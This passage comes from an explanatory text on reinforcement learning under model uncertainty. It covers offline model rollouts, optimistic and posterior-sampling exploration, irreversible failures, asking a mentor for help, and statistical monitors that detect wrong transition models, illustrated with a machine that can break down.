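The value network supplies only the last term of the estimated return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that term has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. A long rollout therefore replaces most of the value network's unreliable estimate with predicted rewards, which is an improvement if the model is accurate enough.

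To keep the predictions usable, the program ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It then uses the value network's estimate, whereas MOReL applies a large penalty. The program also rescales the signals inside each network, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. On HalfCheetah, predictions without this rescaling diverged after about ten steps. With both measures, rollouts commonly lasted between 64 and 512 steps.

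Scores fell sharply when Ni and colleagues shortened the rollouts by lowering the disagreement limit. When 1% of the recorded pairs exceeded the limit, the average score on the twelve D4RL data sets fell from 80.1 to 45.1. When 10% exceeded it, the score fell to 22.5, and the estimated values were far higher than the policies' real performance. This agrees with what Sims and colleagues found about inflated values at the end of short rollouts.

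The best penalty-based competitor averaged 83.6 on the same data sets, so NEUBAY came close without surpassing it overall. Across 33 data sets from four groups of tasks, it achieved the best average result so far on seven, and three of those gains were statistically significant. The results depended strongly on the data:

- On poor-quality data, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 data sets.
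- On data of medium quality with moderate coverage, it was among the best on 5 of 7.
- On data of medium quality with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. In a group of maze tasks, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best method with a model.

Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed its average D4RL score, while the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. On Hopper's medium data, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while in the mazes every penalty made the results worse. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on the data set, so someone has to choose it for each one.

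Ni and colleagues tuned two of their method's settings for each data set by testing policies in the true environment, and they note that the competing methods were tuned the same way. A hospital or factory that can use only old records cannot do this, so small differences between benchmark averages are a poor guide to which method would work best there.

The gambling machine is a case where a policy that learns during use has an advantage. The known arm pays out half the time. A planner with a large penalty always pulls it, even if the untried arm is better. The Bayesian policy tries the untried arm for a while and then keeps pulling whichever arm pays more, so it loses a little if the untried arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

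Trying the fast speed for one step on the two-speed machine is more dangerous, because the policy would learn of its mistake only when the machine broke down, and a breakdown is permanent. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend their method where the policy can safely adapt during use, and suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

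## Can the estimates be corrected after deployment?

A deployed policy keeps producing data, but only about the actions it takes. When errors in P̂ make an action look better than it is, the planner chooses it, observes the results and lowers the estimate, though the action may do harm in the meantime. The opposite error persists, because the planner avoids actions that look worse than they are and never collects the data that would raise their estimates.

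Suppose that the machine's true p is 0.005, so that fast running is worth 18.26. About one in ten sets of twenty trials will still contain a failure. A plug-in planner with such a set runs the machine slowly, which gives it no data about p, so it never corrects its estimate and goes on losing 2.26 indefinitely. If p is instead 0.05 and the trials contain no failure, the planner runs the machine fast. Each step that the machine survives seems to confirm the estimate, and the planner discovers the error only when the machine breaks down permanently, which is too late to correct it.

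This asymmetry also biases learners' beliefs, a result psychologists call the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example with payoffs that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is not. The final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative for 59% of learners, because fewer draws follow a bad start, so it weighs more in the average. The optimizer's curse inflates the estimate for a newly chosen policy, but the errors that remain after long use are mostly underestimates.

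### Optimism within confidence limits

One remedy is to give poorly tested actions the benefit of the doubt. R-Max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, treats any action with too few trials as if it led to the highest possible reward. The planner therefore tries the action and finds out. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, uses confidence limits instead of a fixed number of trials. It builds an uncertainty set much as a robust planner does, but plans for the best case in the set:

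1. For each state-action pair, count the trials so far, N, and compute the average reward and the observed transition frequencies.
2. Form the set of MDPs that fit the data. At step t, this allows each pair's transition probabilities to differ from the observed frequencies by an L1 distance of up to √(14S · log(2At/δ)/N), with a similar margin for its average reward.
3. Find the policy and the MDP in the set that together give the highest average reward per step. A form of value iteration does this by moving as much probability as the set allows to the most valuable next state.
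4. Follow that policy until the number of trials of some pair has doubled, then return to step 1.

Jaksch and colleagues measure *total regret* over T steps, which is T times the best achievable average reward minus the rewards actually collected, without discounting. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the total regret is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

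Here D is the *diameter* of the MDP, the average time the fastest policy takes to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. The bound grows only slightly faster than √T, so the regret per step falls towards zero.

The proof works because the planner is optimistic. If the set contains the true MDP, the chosen policy's average reward in the optimistic MDP is at least about as high as the best achievable in the true MDP. The regret is therefore roughly the difference between what the policy earns in the optimistic MDP and in the true one. At each step, this difference is at most about D times the L1 ball's radius, and the radius shrinks as 1/√N. Adding these bounds over T steps and SA pairs gives a multiple of √(SAT), and the radius contributes another factor of √S.

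Suppose a crew can repair the broken machine in ten steps on average. With p = 0.05, going from working to broken takes longer, 20 steps on average at the fast setting, so D is 20. At δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the highest possible regret for the first 78 million steps. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) proves a tighter bound for a later algorithm, UCRL-V. Apart from logarithmic factors, this bound grows as √(DSAT), the best rate that any algorithm can guarantee.

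### Sampling a model and planning over beliefs

Posterior sampling uses a random draw instead of searching for the best case. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) divide time into episodes of τ steps. At the start of each episode, the planner draws one transition function from its posterior and follows the best policy for it until the episode ends. After twenty fast trials without failure and a uniform prior, the probability that p is below the threshold of 1/76 is 0.24, so the planner would run the machine fast in about a quarter of such draws.

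The expected regret of posterior sampling is at most a constant multiple of τS√(AT log(SAT)). Osband and colleagues compared it with UCRL2 on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming against the current often fails but leads to the largest reward. Over 10,000 steps, posterior sampling had a total regret of 69 and UCRL2 had 1,260. They point out that UCRL2's separate limits allow every estimate to be wrong at once, as rectangular sets do. But the guarantee for posterior sampling is an average over the prior, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the method may learn slowly in some hard MDPs. Later algorithms combine posterior sampling with optimism to get worst-case guarantees.

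Neither approach calculates whether an experiment is worth its cost. A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* does so by making the planner's belief b, its current posterior over transition functions, part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the Bellman equation:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) ]

P(s′ | s, b, a) is the transition probability averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief updated after the move to s′. The value of a trial therefore includes the benefit of acting on its result.

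Suppose the factory can immediately replace a broken machine with another that has the same p, at a cost of 2. Running fast is then worthwhile if p is below 0.1. With a uniform prior, a planner that must choose one speed forever would break even on average by running fast after eight trials without failure, while a planner that can return to running slowly at the first failure would already gain on average by running fast after four such trials.

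With the original machine, planning over beliefs makes no difference. The planner still waits for 62 trials, as it did when it chose one speed by averaging over the posterior. This is because only a breakdown could make it switch from fast to slow, and the machine no longer works after a breakdown.

Exact planning over beliefs is intractable because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) approximates it by simulating many possible futures, each with one transition function drawn from the posterior. In a standard maze test, the method collected an average reward of 965, compared with 818 for the next best method.

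### When a state cannot be left

If a breakdown is permanent, no policy leads from the broken state back to the working one. The diameter D is then infinite, and the bound for UCRL2 no longer applies. Its proof fails at the assumption that no state is worth over D more than another, which depends on a planner in the worse state being able to reach the better one in D steps. The bound for posterior sampling doesn't apply either, because it relies on every episode starting afresh, which would require someone to supply a working machine.

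Optimism is especially dangerous here. After one failure in twenty trials, the 95% lower limit on p is about 0.003, so an optimistic planner still runs the machine fast. It would need a second failure to change its choice, but the first failure in service permanently ends the machine's operation.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. Some published guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the learner with the best policy only from the states it has reached. By that standard, a planner that has broken the machine has no further regret, because every action now earns nothing.

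Other methods rely on prior knowledge and typically limit the expected cost of accidents while the planner learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lists what such results assume: the planner knows from the start a policy that stays well within the limit, someone resets the system periodically, and the planner can observe the safety costs. Running the machine slowly is a known safe policy. But if the limit is a 5% chance of a breakdown, the planner cannot take even one fast step after twenty trials without failure, since p could be as high as 0.139. It therefore keeps the machine safe by running it slowly, which teaches it nothing more about p.

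Warning signs can help correct the estimate if engineers know how they relate to the danger. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues uses known links between probabilities, and can narrow the estimate even for a transition that nobody has observed. Suppose a fast step can break the machine only by overheating it, and one overheating in ten breaks it. The planner then needs only 22 fast steps without overheating, instead of 227 without a breakdown, to run fast with 95% confidence. If p is 0.05, half of all fast steps overheat the machine, so the planner will probably get a warning within two steps, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the first overheating also breaks the machine.

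Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor. In familiar states, the learner follows an ordinary learning algorithm. When the current state is too far from every state in which the mentor has demonstrated the proposed action, the learner asks and does what the mentor would do. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the number of questions and the regret relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, even with infinitely many states and irreversible errors. If n numbers describe each state, both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and 534,000 when n is 10.

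They acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure perfectly how similar two states are. The learner is also limited by what its mentor knows. If the engineer doesn't know p either, the learner may match the engineer's choices and still run the machine at the wrong speed.

A person can sometimes repair the damage as well as prevent it. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) considers robots that get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. Its algorithm learns to recognise and avoid such states, and requests help if the robot enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods.

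### Comparing observed with predicted transitions

A system can also check its estimate without experimenting, by comparing the transitions it observes with the predictions of P̂ or the uncertainty set. If it recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every step, however, the interval will eventually exclude the true probability by chance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore constructs intervals that remain valid however often they are recomputed.

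*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that bet against the model. A monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, at every step, stakes all its wealth on what the next state will be. The payoffs must be fair, meaning that no transition function in the uncertainty set gives the monitor an expected profit. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α. If the set contains P, the probability of an alarm is at most α, however long the system runs.

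In their example, an agent moves left and right along a line. The uncertainty set allows each move a probability of 0.65 to 0.85 of going the intended way. An unmodelled wind changes this probability to 0.95 for rightward moves and 0.55 for leftward moves. One fair bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.1 if a rightward move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Even at 0.85, the highest success rate in the set, the expected multiplier is 0.995. In the wind, wealth typically grows by 4.6% per rightward move and reaches 20, the alarm level for α = 0.05, after about 67 of them.

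Whether a monitor detects an error depends on what it records. If the agent moves left and right equally often, 75% of its moves succeed in the wind, which is within the predicted range. A monitor that counts only successes will therefore never detect the wind, but one that also records the direction will. Testing every transition separately avoids this problem but requires many visits to each state. Kurečka and colleagues propose a compromise that pools evidence from transitions with similar features, such as the agent's position. In 925 tests across 23 environments, their monitor detected errors faster than existing monitors, and using more features greatly reduced the number of errors missed.

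### How many observations detection takes

The best possible detection time depends on how different the true and assumed probabilities are. Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, prove that for small α, a test needs on average about

log(1/α) / K

observations. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true transition probabilities from the assumed ones, averaged over states according to how often the system visits them. If a set of transition functions is under test, K is the divergence from the closest one. The table applies this formula to fast steps at α = 0.05, assuming that the factory replaces the machine after every breakdown.

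| Assumed p | True p | Fast steps needed | Breakdowns in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 73 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 145 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 3,020 | 181 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 121 | 1 |

Large errors show up fairly quickly, but small ones take thousands of steps to detect and can still change the best policy if p is near the threshold. In the last row, 121 fast steps would be enough to discover that the machine is much safer than assumed, but a planner that runs the machine slowly will never take them. Errors in rarely visited states also take a long time to find. If only one step in a hundred is fast, detecting the error in the first row takes 7,300 steps.

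Reducing the false-alarm probability α from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the detection time by only 2.3, because the time depends on the logarithm of 1/α. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) relies on this property to build a policy around a continuous test of the assumed transition function.

The formula assumes that the system can return to every state, so it does not apply to a single machine that breaks for good. Such a machine breaks at most once. Suppose the assumed p is 0.01 and α is 0.05. A machine with p = 0.01 breaks within its first five fast steps in 4.9% of runs, so a monitor that waits for a breakdown can raise the alarm only if the breakdown comes within those five steps. By then the alarm can protect only other machines of the same type.

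### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is evidence that the true transition function lies outside the uncertainty set, but it does not identify that function. Kurečka and colleagues suggest that an alarm should trigger a response from a separate safety controller or a human overseer.

Falling back to a baseline policy is the fastest response, and it makes sense if the fault does not also affect the baseline. For example, running the machine slowly can serve as the baseline if wear has affected only the fast setting. If wear has made both speeds dangerous, stopping the machine may be the safe response.

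Replanning after an alarm requires deciding which data to keep, because the alarm is of little use if the planner keeps averaging over data from before the change. Suppose the first-year log contains ten thousand fast steps with 100 breakdowns, and an alarm comes after another 73 steps with four breakdowns. Pooling all the data gives p̂ = 0.0103, which is still below the threshold of 0.013, so the plug-in planner continues to run the machine fast. The recent steps alone give 0.055, so the planner slows the machine down.

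Jaksch and colleagues avoid the need for an alarm by restarting UCRL2 on a fixed schedule and discarding all earlier data each time. Setting the schedule requires knowing in advance how many times the MDP will change. The regret bound then grows roughly as T^(2/3) instead of √T, and it still assumes that every state remains reachable.

Replanning also takes time that a moving robot may not have. Online planners save time by searching only the futures that could follow from the present state. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) adds worst-case transitions to such a search and proves that its error shrinks as 1/√n with n simulations, so quadrupling the simulations halves the error. In tests on two small problems, a gambling game and a walk across a slippery frozen lake, the method handled a wrong model better than the standard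 search.

A planner that runs out of time also needs limits on the error from its unfinished search. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) calculates these limits from the probability of the futures that the search has not examined. If ten steps remain, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the unexamined futures account for at most two of those steps on average, the true worst-case value is at most 2 above the calculated one. The search can stop once the limits prove that one action is best. They cover only errors from the incomplete search, not errors in the uncertainty set.

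Handing control to a person helps only if that person is alert, unlike the driver in the fatal Uber test, and has time to understand the problem and act. The system therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. The machine can run slowly until an engineer arrives, but an aircraft on a collision course doesn't have time to wait for advice.
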